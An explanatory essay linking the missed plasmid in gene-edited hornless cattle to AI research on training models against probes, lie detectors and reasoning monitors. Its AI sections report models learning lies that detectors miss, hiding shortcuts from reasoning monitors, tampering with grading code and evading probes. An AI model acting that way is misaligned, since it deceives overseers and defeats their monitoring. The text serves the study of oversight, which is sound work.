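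Five calves were born, none with horn buds. Two were still alive at 10 months, according to The Scientist's *Genetically Engineered Hornless Dairy Calves*. These two bulls, Spotigy and Buri, went to the University of California, Davis, for research.

### Why the tests missed the plasmid

The developers checked the edit with a test that copies the DNA around the target site and measures its length. The horned version gives a fragment of 389 letters and the Celtic version one of 591, because the Celtic variant adds 212 letters and removes 10. But the plasmid had integrated beside the variant and left the measured stretch intact. When researchers at Davis later ran this test on Buri's calves, those with the plasmid gave the same result as those without it.

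The developers also sequenced the bulls' whole genomes to look for unintended changes. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, and software places each fragment where it best matches a reference cattle genome. Fragments of a bacterial plasmid have no proper match there, so a search for differences from that genome can easily miss them. To find the plasmid, the developers needed to compare the fragments with the plasmid's sequence. Carlson told Pesquisa FAPESP that the laboratory did not look for the plasmid directly because researchers considered such insertions rare.

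The 2016 paper stated that the animals were "free of off-target effects". *Gene Editing Mishaps Highlight Need for FDA Oversight*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, quotes this statement and says that government scientists later found off-target effects. But the plasmid was at the target site, so the original statement may have been correct. The developers had looked for unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome and missed one beside the edit.

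### The discovery in public data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates gene-edited animals. In 2018 its scientists were developing a way to analyse sequence data from edited animals and needed a data set with known results to test it on. They chose Carlson and colleagues' public data set, which they believed was the only one available for edited animals. In early 2019 they found the plasmid's sequence in the data, almost by accident.

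Norris, Lee and colleagues posted *Template plasmid integration in germline genome-edited cattle* in July 2019, and *Nature Biotechnology* published it in 2020. They found that one copy of the chromosome contained the intended variant, the whole plasmid and a second copy of the repair template. The plasmid was about 3,900 letters long, and with the second template the unintended DNA came to roughly 5,500 letters, compared with an intended insertion of 212.

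The plasmid included two antibiotic-resistance genes, one for neomycin and kanamycin and the other for ampicillin. Such genes let laboratories use antibiotics to kill bacteria that have not taken up a plasmid. The Ecologist's *Antibiotic resistance in ‘gene-edited’ cattle* (2019) reports that both bulls carried the resistance genes. The Counter's *FDA finds a surprise in gene-edited cattle* points out that neomycin and ampicillin are common treatments for sick cattle.

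### Buri's six calves

The Davis researchers had already used Buri for breeding when the FDA found the plasmid. *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull* (Young, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) describes how they inseminated ten horned Hereford cows with his semen, which produced five male calves and one female in September 2017. For comparison, they raised three purebred Hereford calves and three calves sired by Buri's horned Holstein father.

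By eight months all six comparison calves had horns, and none of Buri's calves did. His sons grew small scurs, which are horny growths not firmly attached to the skull. Scurs are common in males with one copy of a polled variant.

Veterinarians examined the calves at about one week, 8 months and 12 months, and found them healthy. The only abnormality in Buri's calves was an undescended testicle in one male, who failed his breeding examination. Buri had the same condition, which is moderately heritable. Buri and this calf both carried the plasmid, but so did two other sons without the condition. One affected calf is too few to tell whether the plasmid contributed.

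Buri had one copy of the Celtic variant with the plasmid attached and one without it. Four calves inherited the copy with the plasmid and two inherited the other, a split that could easily arise by chance. All six were hornless, so no one could tell by looking which had bacterial DNA. Young and colleagues sequenced 28 cattle, including the calves and their parents, and found no other unintended changes from the edit.

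The researchers also found no sign that the plasmid had harmed the animals, but four calves are too few to rule out harm. If the plasmid made one in five carriers ill, there would still be a 41% chance that none in a group of four became ill. The study also covered only one generation of offspring.

### The dispute over regulation

In 2017 the FDA proposed treating each intentional change to an animal's DNA as a new animal drug. Developers would need to describe the edited site and any unintended changes, and the agency recommended inheritance data from at least two generations. Steven Solomon, who directed the FDA's veterinary centre, argued that the plasmid showed why this oversight was necessary "even when the intended modification seeks to replicate a naturally occurring mutation", according to Agri-Pulse's *FDA stresses importance of animal biotech regulation*.

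Young and colleagues thought the proposal was out of proportion to the risk. Plant breeders routinely screen for leftover plasmid DNA, and animal researchers could do the same, or avoid the problem by supplying the template as single-stranded DNA without a plasmid. Every calf naturally has 30 to 40 new mutations, which regulators don't ask conventional breeders to look for. The first engineered food animal to get through the FDA's process, a salmon, took more than ten years and cost millions of dollars. Small companies and university researchers could rarely afford that, especially with cattle, which take years to produce each generation.

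*Nature Biotechnology*'s editors also criticised the FDA. According to *FDA defends CRISPR-edited animal rules likely to block most uses* (2020), from the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project, they wrote that the proposal conflicted with the evidence and seemed mainly intended to avoid lawsuits from groups opposed to genetic engineering.

The two sides also disagreed about the resistance genes. The microbiologist John Heritage raised the possibility that bacteria living in cattle could pick them up. José Fernando Garcia, whose company had planned to import Buri's semen into Brazil, replied that the genes lack the control sequences they would need to work in a mammal. This is a good reason to expect no effect on the cattle, but it doesn't answer Heritage, whose concern was bacteria. Nobody has reported such a transfer from these animals.

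Both sides had interests in the outcome. Recombinetics helped fund the study of Buri's calves, along with the US Department of Agriculture, while the FDA was defending its own authority.

The case is stronger evidence for independent checks than for the full drug-approval process. Requiring whole-genome sequencing would not have been enough, because the developers had already done it. A simple search for the plasmid's sequence would have revealed the fault, but neither Recombinetics nor the Davis researchers ran one until the FDA had found the plasmid. The comparison with natural mutations is less convincing here than for small changes, since cattle breeding does not normally add an entire bacterial plasmid.

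FDA rules barred Buri and his sons from the food supply, so the researchers killed and incinerated them. They kept his daughter, Princess, who carried the plasmid, and planned to test her milk.

### The cancelled project in Brazil

Brazil's biosafety commission had decided that Buri's semen did not count as genetically modified, because the intended variant occurs naturally in other cattle. It based this decision on the data available before the FDA's discovery. Breeders planned to produce about ten calves in Brazil and study them for a few years, according to WIRED. If the calves did well, the next step was to edit a better dairy bull.

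The FDA's finding ended the project. The Counter reports that Brazilian regulators could no longer treat the cattle as unmodified. A member of the commission told Pesquisa FAPESP that AgroPartners, the importing company, had itself asked to cancel the process. Garcia said the semen never reached Brazil.

The project still comes up in arguments about Brazilian regulation. A 2026 update by the Genetic Literacy Project concludes that the cattle project strengthened activists' claims that Brazil's approval system is too permissive, without causing a surge of opposition to gene editing.

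### Checks and US decisions since then

Researchers now have better ways to make and check the same kind of edit. In *CRISPR/Cas12a mediated knock-in of the Polled Celtic variant*, Schuster, Aldag and colleagues (2020) used a newer cutting system to insert the variant from an Angus cow into cells from a horned Holstein bull. *The genomes of precision edited cloned calves*, a study of a different edit, describes using two kinds of sequencing to check for leftover plasmid and for changes elsewhere in the genome. The researchers found no unintended changes that they could attribute to editing.

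The FDA may also let a developer sell edited food animals without full approval if, after reviewing them, it understands the risks and has no safety concerns. It first did this in March 2022, for two beef cattle edited to have a short, "slick" coat (Food Safety Magazine, *FDA Makes Low-Risk Determination for Marketing of Genome-Edited Beef Cattle Products*, 2022). It issued a supplementary assessment of slick-coated cattle in 2025. According to the review *Genetically Modified Animal-Derived Products*, some researchers still worry about side effects, because the biological system involved affects more than the coat and might influence liver function.

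On March 3, 2026, the FDA made a similar decision about the Celtic variant. The FDA's *Risk Assessment Summary* (2026) covers four beef bulls from Acceligen, two Black Wagyu and two Hereford. The company had edited cattle stem cells with CRISPR-Cas12a, the cutting system Schuster and colleagues used. The FDA reviewed a comparison of each bull's genome with the genome of the unedited cells it came from. This comparison helps distinguish new changes from variants the cells already had.

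All four bulls had the intended variant on both chromosome copies, and all four also had other changes:

- In both Wagyu bulls, a region where the two chromosome copies were identical had grown larger. It lay about a million letters from the edit.
- Each Hereford bull had a different duplicated stretch of DNA, between 50,000 and 650,000 letters from a place where the enzyme might have cut.

The FDA could not tell whether editing had caused these changes or they had arisen naturally, the difficulty Young and colleagues had predicted. The agency judged that none of the changes posed an identified risk. The health records covered a little over two years for the Wagyu bulls and about 11 months for the Herefords. They included one umbilical infection and one case of lameness, and both cleared up.

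The agency does not object to the sale of these four bulls, their offspring or their meat, but it will review any further founder animals before they go on the market. As of March 2026, FDA's *Intentional Genomic Alterations (IGAs) in Animals* listed no hornless dairy cattle among its risk-reviewed animals.

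## Experiments that train AI models on internal signals

Breeders can select animals by their DNA or edit the DNA, as Recombinetics has. AI researchers who can read a signal inside a model can also use it in several ways, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose.

### Activations, probes and gradients

A language model processes text in layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer computes a set of numbers, often thousands, called activations. The model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training, determine how the layers compute these activations.

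The simplest probe for a property such as dishonesty is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. Researchers fit the probe's weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) and the constant b to examples labelled honest or dishonest, much as geneticists fit marker effects to performance records. They often judge a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random dishonest example above a random honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

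Developers train the language model itself by gradient descent. They define a loss, which measures error, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. If the loss includes a probe's score, this calculation runs back through the probe. Training can then change the activations to improve the score, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

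In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A probe can contribute to the reward, but the gradient doesn't run back through it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, explains that training therefore doesn't directly push the model to disguise its activations while keeping the same answer. Training can still favour dishonest answers that the probe misses.

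### Four uses of an internal signal

| Use | What the signal affects |
|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Which answers people or software inspect or block |
| Choosing training data or checkpoints | Which examples the model learns from, or which saved copy of the model developers keep |
| Reward or penalty | Which answers training makes more likely |
| Direct change of activations | The model's computation, during training or in use |

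Genomic selection most resembles the second use, because breeders choose among animals that already exist.

Probes can work well as monitors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites earlier research in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe can become inaccurate as the model changes, even if nobody trains the model against it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of further training. The model still held the information, but in a different arrangement. In all nine cases tested, a simple mathematical conversion between the old and new activations restored the probe's performance.

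### An early penalty for flattery

Language models tend to agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. One source of the problem is the reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward model may score sycophantic answers highly.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe for sycophancy to the reward model's own activations and subtracted its score:

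new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between answers as the original reward did. For each of 300 poems, they then asked a language model for feedback, telling it that the user liked the poem, disliked it, or neither. The language model wrote up to 32 answers, and the reward model picked the best.

Choosing from more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less when the penalty was added. Papadatos and Freedman used the reward only to choose among finished answers, not to train the language model. Their experiment shows that the probe could improve selection, but not what would happen if the model adapted to the probe over many rounds of training.

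### Filtering training data

Developers can also use a signal from inside a model to help choose its training data. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. To find each direction, they had the model answer questions both with and without the trait, averaged the activations for each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other.

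They then used these vectors to screen training data by comparing each example's response with the one the model would naturally give to the same prompt. If the example's response lay much further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, training on it would probably make the model more sycophantic. This method flagged whole data sets and individual examples, including some problematic ones that a language model reading the text had missed.

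Discarding the flagged examples creates little pressure toward activations that evade detection, because the model learns only from the examples that remain. But any harmful examples that the filter misses stay in the data.

### Honesty or evasion with the same lie detector

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences the labels on training data. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer, meaning one that contradicted the background information. They fitted a probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using correct labels for 5% of the examples.

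They then simulated reviewers who prefer lies unless the detector warns them. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. These scores determined the probability that a reviewer would prefer one answer to the other, so reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these preferences in two ways. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it writes new answers and a reward model trained on the same preferences scores them. Three of the trained models gave these results:

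| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models gave deceptive answers to most questions once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose only gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

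A rough calculation suggests why the methods differed. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t points. Telling the truth earns 1 point, so lying earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But the GRPO models became deceptive at much higher detection rates, so they must have learned to produce the kinds of lies the detector missed. The DPO models had less opportunity to learn this because they never tried out new answers during training. DPO is therefore closer to using the signal to choose training data, while GRPO uses it as a reward.

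The results also depended on a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the model close to a trusted one, and checking the result with a separate monitor. They used one data set and simulated reviewers, so the thresholds may differ elsewhere. Larger models might also need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. Deception generally increased when they gave GRPO a reward model with better information about the rewards.

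### Rewards read from a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding AI models. Their method has four steps:

1. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and another estimates whether each is false.
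3. The model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct each suspicious claim.
4. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The probes were trained on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, produced using web searches. During Gemma's training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma model as it processed the new responses, so the model in training could not improve its score just by changing its own activations. The reward also depended on whether a response was readable and on topic.

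The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, and 13 points came from withdrawing or correcting errors. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims by roughly 31% using the same monitoring and insertion with the untrained model, so more than half of the improvement was possible without training on the probes.

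The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard tests also changed little. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the responses.

Prasad and colleagues never rewarded the model for satisfying the two probes that looked for false claims, so those probes could serve as a separate check. On the trained model, 85% of the claims those two probes flagged were false, but they found only 56% of all false claims. The probes used for rewards also worked on the trained model's own activations. This is good evidence that a probe can keep working after it is used in training. But Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so the probes and the evaluation could share some of its mistakes.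 Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand, and they acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

In another success described in the literature review, researchers trained a model to solve programming problems in an environment where it could tamper with the code that graded it. A penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated this cheating in every run. The probe worked better than a monitor that used the correct answers but had its accuracy artificially lowered to 90%. The researchers suspected the probe picked up early signs of cheating. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

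In both tasks, a model could often do well honestly, by correcting a false claim or admitting uncertainty in one and by solving the programming problem properly in the other. Other experiments have confirmed that models can learn to evade probes, especially when training rewards the behaviour the probe detects.

### Changing activations directly

Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations or remove it while the model runs. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt by Rimsky and colleagues to reduce sycophancy in two Llama 2 models this way. Subtracting a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy as expected, but so did adding it, which suggests the direction did not represent sycophancy alone.

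Chen and colleagues also changed activations during training, adding the direction for an unwanted trait while the model learned from data that would normally produce that trait. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it. Once the researchers stopped adding the direction, the finished model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

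*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite approach. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, the method replaces each set of activations a with:

a − (a · v)v

This removes the part of the activations that lies along v, so the model has to learn its task without using that concept. In one test, the researchers trained models to write insecure code, which can also make them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted concepts during training cut these answers about tenfold, while the models still learned the coding task. This worked without changing the training data, but the researchers first had to identify the right concepts.

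Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who took part in this work, writes in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* that he expects such methods to work best when the model has another way to do its task. If the model can do well only by defeating the intervention, training will push it hard to do so.

### Training activations to stay readable

Dingeto trained a model so that its activations would be easier to read. The method adds small predictors that try to identify chosen information from the activations, such as which words appeared recently. Developers train the predictors together with the model, and the gradient passes back through the predictors into the model. The correct answers come from the text itself, so training favours activations that contain accurate information.

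Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. New probes that were not used in training recognised 64 chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on an ordinary model. The best version gave the correct next word about 1% less probability on average, a drop that could not be distinguished from zero. With 512 chosen words, the drop was 13 to 18%.

The fresh probes were necessary because the training loss could be misleading. In one version with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, even though fresh probes detected no new information.

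The improvement in readability was also limited to the chosen words, and it faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stayed in use. Changing the readable information in the activations barely affected the model's behaviour, so a model might hold information in a readable form but rely on something else to produce its answers.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

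Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty to this reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

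If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the wording would have seen the number mentioned fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

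The case is strong evidence against penalising written reasoning that developers also want to monitor, but weaker evidence about activations. A model can take the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but it still needs its activations to compute the answer. It might, however, come to represent the shortcut in a way that a particular probe misses. According to the literature review, researchers can fit new probes to other layers or other data after training, whereas no monitor of written reasoning can detect a plan that has disappeared from the text.

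### Never train on it, or study it

Some AI safety researchers think developers should never train on the signals they use for monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI using interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers need these techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on them means "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking".

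Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with both for language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to detect any bad thought. He defends research on a different design, which he thinks is closer to the human brain. In this design, the reward would change the system's goals but would not directly change the beliefs that the tool reads. He accepts that such a system could still learn to repeat a deceptive plan that escaped detection by chance.

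Nanda thinks researchers should study the technique in language models too. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". Some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as ensuring that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test. He also questions how much developers would lose, writing that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust".

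A commenter replied that the objection was less to research than to a company selling the technique to leading AI developers, because "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment". Nanda doubted that these developers would adopt it soon, since changing their training systems would be difficult. Another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days.

They also disagreed about how easily training would break a probe. Nanda is less concerned about reinforcement learning, where the gradient doesn't pass through the probe. A third commenter suspected that reinforcement learning might be worse, because it could teach the model to avoid many probes at once. Refitting is routine in breeding, but Nanda worries that refitting a probe every hundred steps or so could produce a model that no probe can read easily. If the probe is frozen instead, he expects that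 researchers could probably fit a new one after training. The literature review suggests that periodic refitting might be useful, but cites a study in which it made little difference to honesty.

The review says developers may train on internal signals if they keep other measures for checking the result. This works only if those measures don't fail in the same way as the signals used in training. Two probes fitted to similar data may miss the same lies, or training against one may also weaken the other. The review warns that this overlap is hard to measure and advises developers not to train on signals similar to those they use for evaluation.

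## How the proxies fail in cattle and in AI models

Refitting can help breeders and still cause trouble for AI developers, because selecting cattle and training a model change different things.

### Selective breeding as an analogy for training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to fail in a similar way, by producing systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers trained them for.

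Some critics reply that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders control the animals' surroundings and decide which traits to favour, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to get along with humans, and most breeds rarely attack without provocation. These critics concede that breeding is cruder, because breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a model. They see this difference as an advantage of training, since it lets developers correct unwanted behaviour more precisely.

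Defenders of the evolution analogy answer that human desires went astray when people moved from hunter-gatherer life into a world with far more options, and that AI systems may face a similar change after training. Others object that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates, so neither analogy fits well. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's own website, AI models learn from human text and artificial tasks and lack the social life in which human love and friendship evolved.

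This debate is about whether training gives a system the goals its developers want. It doesn't cover genomic selection, in which breeders choose animals using a fitted prediction from their DNA. The comparison between genomic selection and training on probes is therefore an inference from the cattle and AI evidence, and neither field has established it.

### Regressional failure: selecting for luck

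Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of this failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It considers a decision-maker who cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and who accepts every candidate whose M is above some threshold.

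In the regressional form, M equals G plus random error. Candidates with a high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error, so on average their G is lower than their M. For example, the average net merit of the top young US bulls of 2010 fell by 21% in three years, compared with 4% for the top bulls that already had daughters.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Geneticists already make this correction by shrinking their estimates. If they shrink them by the right amount, the figures for top-ranked bulls should stay the same on average when new records arrive. The fall in the young bulls' figures therefore suggests that the predictions were biased as well as imprecise.

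The equivalent for a probe is calibration. If a probe rates each claim in a group as 70% likely to be false, about 70% of those claims should be false. Prasad and colleagues checked their probes' calibration before using them as rewards. Developers can use this check to judge how much to trust a high score, provided the new answers resemble those used for the check, but calibration doesn't make a probe more accurate.

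The damage also depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this tail affects whether optimising the measure too far is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form).

Suppose a company ranks 10,000 bulls. True merit and ordinary prediction error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, but faulty data add 10 points to the scores of ten bulls.

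| Bulls kept | Average true merit with the faulty data | Average true merit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Top 10 | About 0 | About 2.4 |

Ten bulls with falsely high scores from faulty data hardly matter under mild selection, but under strict selection they are the only ones the company keeps. A genomic prediction adds up thousands of small marker effects, so most of its errors should follow a roughly normal distribution, and strict selection should keep producing gains. Data faults can still produce extreme values, such as an impossible 22% for one bull's resistance to respiratory disease. Little is known about the size of rare errors in probes, and a model that tries many answers during training has many chances to trigger them.

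### Extremal failure: leaving the familiar range

In the extremal form, optimisation moves the candidates into a range where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because the fitted model was a simplification that worked only near the original data, or because the underlying process is different in the new range.

Both kinds of failure occur in cattle breeding. An additive prediction is a simplification, and it becomes outdated as selection changes the population. In a simulation by Wolc and colleagues, predictions lost more than half their accuracy over eight generations without refitting. The process itself changed in Holsteins, where the relationship between thinness and longevity reversed as milk yields rose.

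Probes also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated Cundy and Gleave's experiment with larger models and with lie detectors fitted to other data. They set each detector's threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, then counted the truthful answers it wrongly flagged. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector fitted to the right data flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers in models with more than a billion parameters. That share rose above 30% when they fitted detectors for the Qwen models to a different set of questions.

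The detectors' accuracy also depended on where the answers came from. The original detectors learned from answers written by people or other AI models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied such a detector to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest settings. They recommend fitting the detector to the model's own answers if training will use those answers. Breeders similarly keep recent relatives of the candidates in the reference population.

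### Causal failure: changing the marker but not the gene

Most SNP markers are only inherited alongside the genes that matter. *On the Accuracy of Genomic Selection* (Rabier, Barre and colleagues, 2016) states that selecting on markers is enough if every relevant gene is strongly associated with at least one of them. Such selection looks like an obvious case for causal failure, in which someone raises the measure without affecting the goal.

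But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal form for interventions. Selecting candidates by a measure that is only correlated with the goal can cause regressional or extremal failures, but it doesn't break the link between the measure and the goal. A breeder who selects a calf for a marker also gets the chromosome around that marker, usually including the useful gene. To produce a causal failure, the breeder would have to edit the marker and leave the gene unchanged. The calf's predicted value would rise, but its daughters wouldn't produce more milk.

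A marker can still stop predicting which version of a gene an animal carries by chance, as happened in Holsteins when a new mutation in a common haplotype caused cholesterol deficiency. But new variants arise independently of the predictor, whether or not the chip can detect them, and breeders can select only from those that exist.

Gradient descent can do what the breeder can't. Suppose a model represents the falsehood of a statement in two activations, a₁ and a₂. They usually rise together, but only a₂ affects what the model writes. A researcher fits a probe with the score 2a₁ and adds that score to the loss:

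total loss = task loss + 2a₁

If a₁ rises by a small amount, the penalty rises by twice that amount, but a change in a₂ doesn't affect it. The penalty therefore pushes training to lower a₁ but doesn't directly push it to lower a₂, so the model can end up with a good probe score and still make the same false statements. Here a₁ corresponds to the marker and a₂ to the gene.

In a real model, many weights affect both activations, so training may lower a₂ as well. Which change training produces depends partly on how much each one reduces task performance. If the model does better by lying, there is training pressure to keep a₂ high, but this pressure is much weaker if honest answers do just as well.

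Reinforcement learning falls between breeding and this example. Training can't directly target the numbers the probe reads, but the model rewarded for a high score also produces the next answers, so lies the probe misses can become more common. Byrnes adds that a lie the probe only partly misses may also earn some reward, and training can then gradually make it harder to detect. Training can also change answers in useless ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because good answers are often long. Training on that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

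Breeding also takes far fewer steps between corrections than AI training does. US evaluators do three main evaluation runs a year, or six or seven per Holstein generation, although daughters' records arrive later. Even if a probe were refitted as often as Nanda fears, the model would go through about 100 training steps between refits, and each step can adjust its weights.

### Adversarial failure: someone games the measure

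In the adversarial form, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The person who offers the reward overlooks a factor that affects the measure, and other people change that factor for profit.

Preferential treatment of valuable cows fits this description closely, and the overlooked factor is better feed and care. A cow can't alter her DNA, and feeding her better doesn't change the markers the chip reads, but people can still distort genomic predictions through the performance records used to fit them.

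An AI model might itself be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, but expected that later models might. But a model can evade a detector without intending to. Training rewarded the lies that the detector missed, so the models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment learned to tell them. A model that understood it was being tested could make the problem worse by behaving well only when it expected a probe.

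### Fixed DNA and changing activations

An animal inherits its DNA at conception, so a laboratory can read the same markers in a newborn calf as in an old cow. A model's activations exist only while it is processing text, and they change with every prompt. Its weights are more like DNA, because they stay the same from one answer to the next and help determine every answer.

An advantage of probes is that they can flag one particular answer as dishonest. A breeder can use DNA to predict what a cow is likely to produce over her life, but not whether she will fall ill on a given day. The disadvantage of a probe is that a reading from one situation may not hold in another.

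Poultry research offers a closer comparison. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an experiment that bred birds for high or low levels of the stress hormone corticosterone during social conflict. The selection worked, but the two lines did not differ in their hormone response to a non-social stressor, so it would not have given breeders generally calmer birds. The review also reports that after a disturbance, a docile strain's heart rate took longer to return to normal than a flighty strain's, possibly because the docile birds were too frightened to move.

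Like an activation in a model, the hormone is a signal produced in response to something. A probe for lying fitted in one setting could have the same weakness, and the false alarms in the experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues show that changing the setting matters. Researchers therefore need to test a probe in several kinds of situation before treating it as a general measure of honesty.

### Choosing among finished models

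Developers can get closer to a breeder's position by using a probe to choose among models without training any of them on the probe. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates this with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

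Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass the test. If a developer discards every model that fails, the first one to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott assumes that a small change in weights would let any misaligned model pass. He expects that if the developer adds the test to the training loss, nearly all models will pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is his judgement about how training would behave.

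The method needs several attempts, because only 18% of the models pass. It also needs a good test and a reasonable supply of aligned models. If 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the rest, the chance that a passing model is aligned would rise only to 2%. One commenter adds that training methods probably succeed or fail together, so retrying would help less than the example suggests.

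A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

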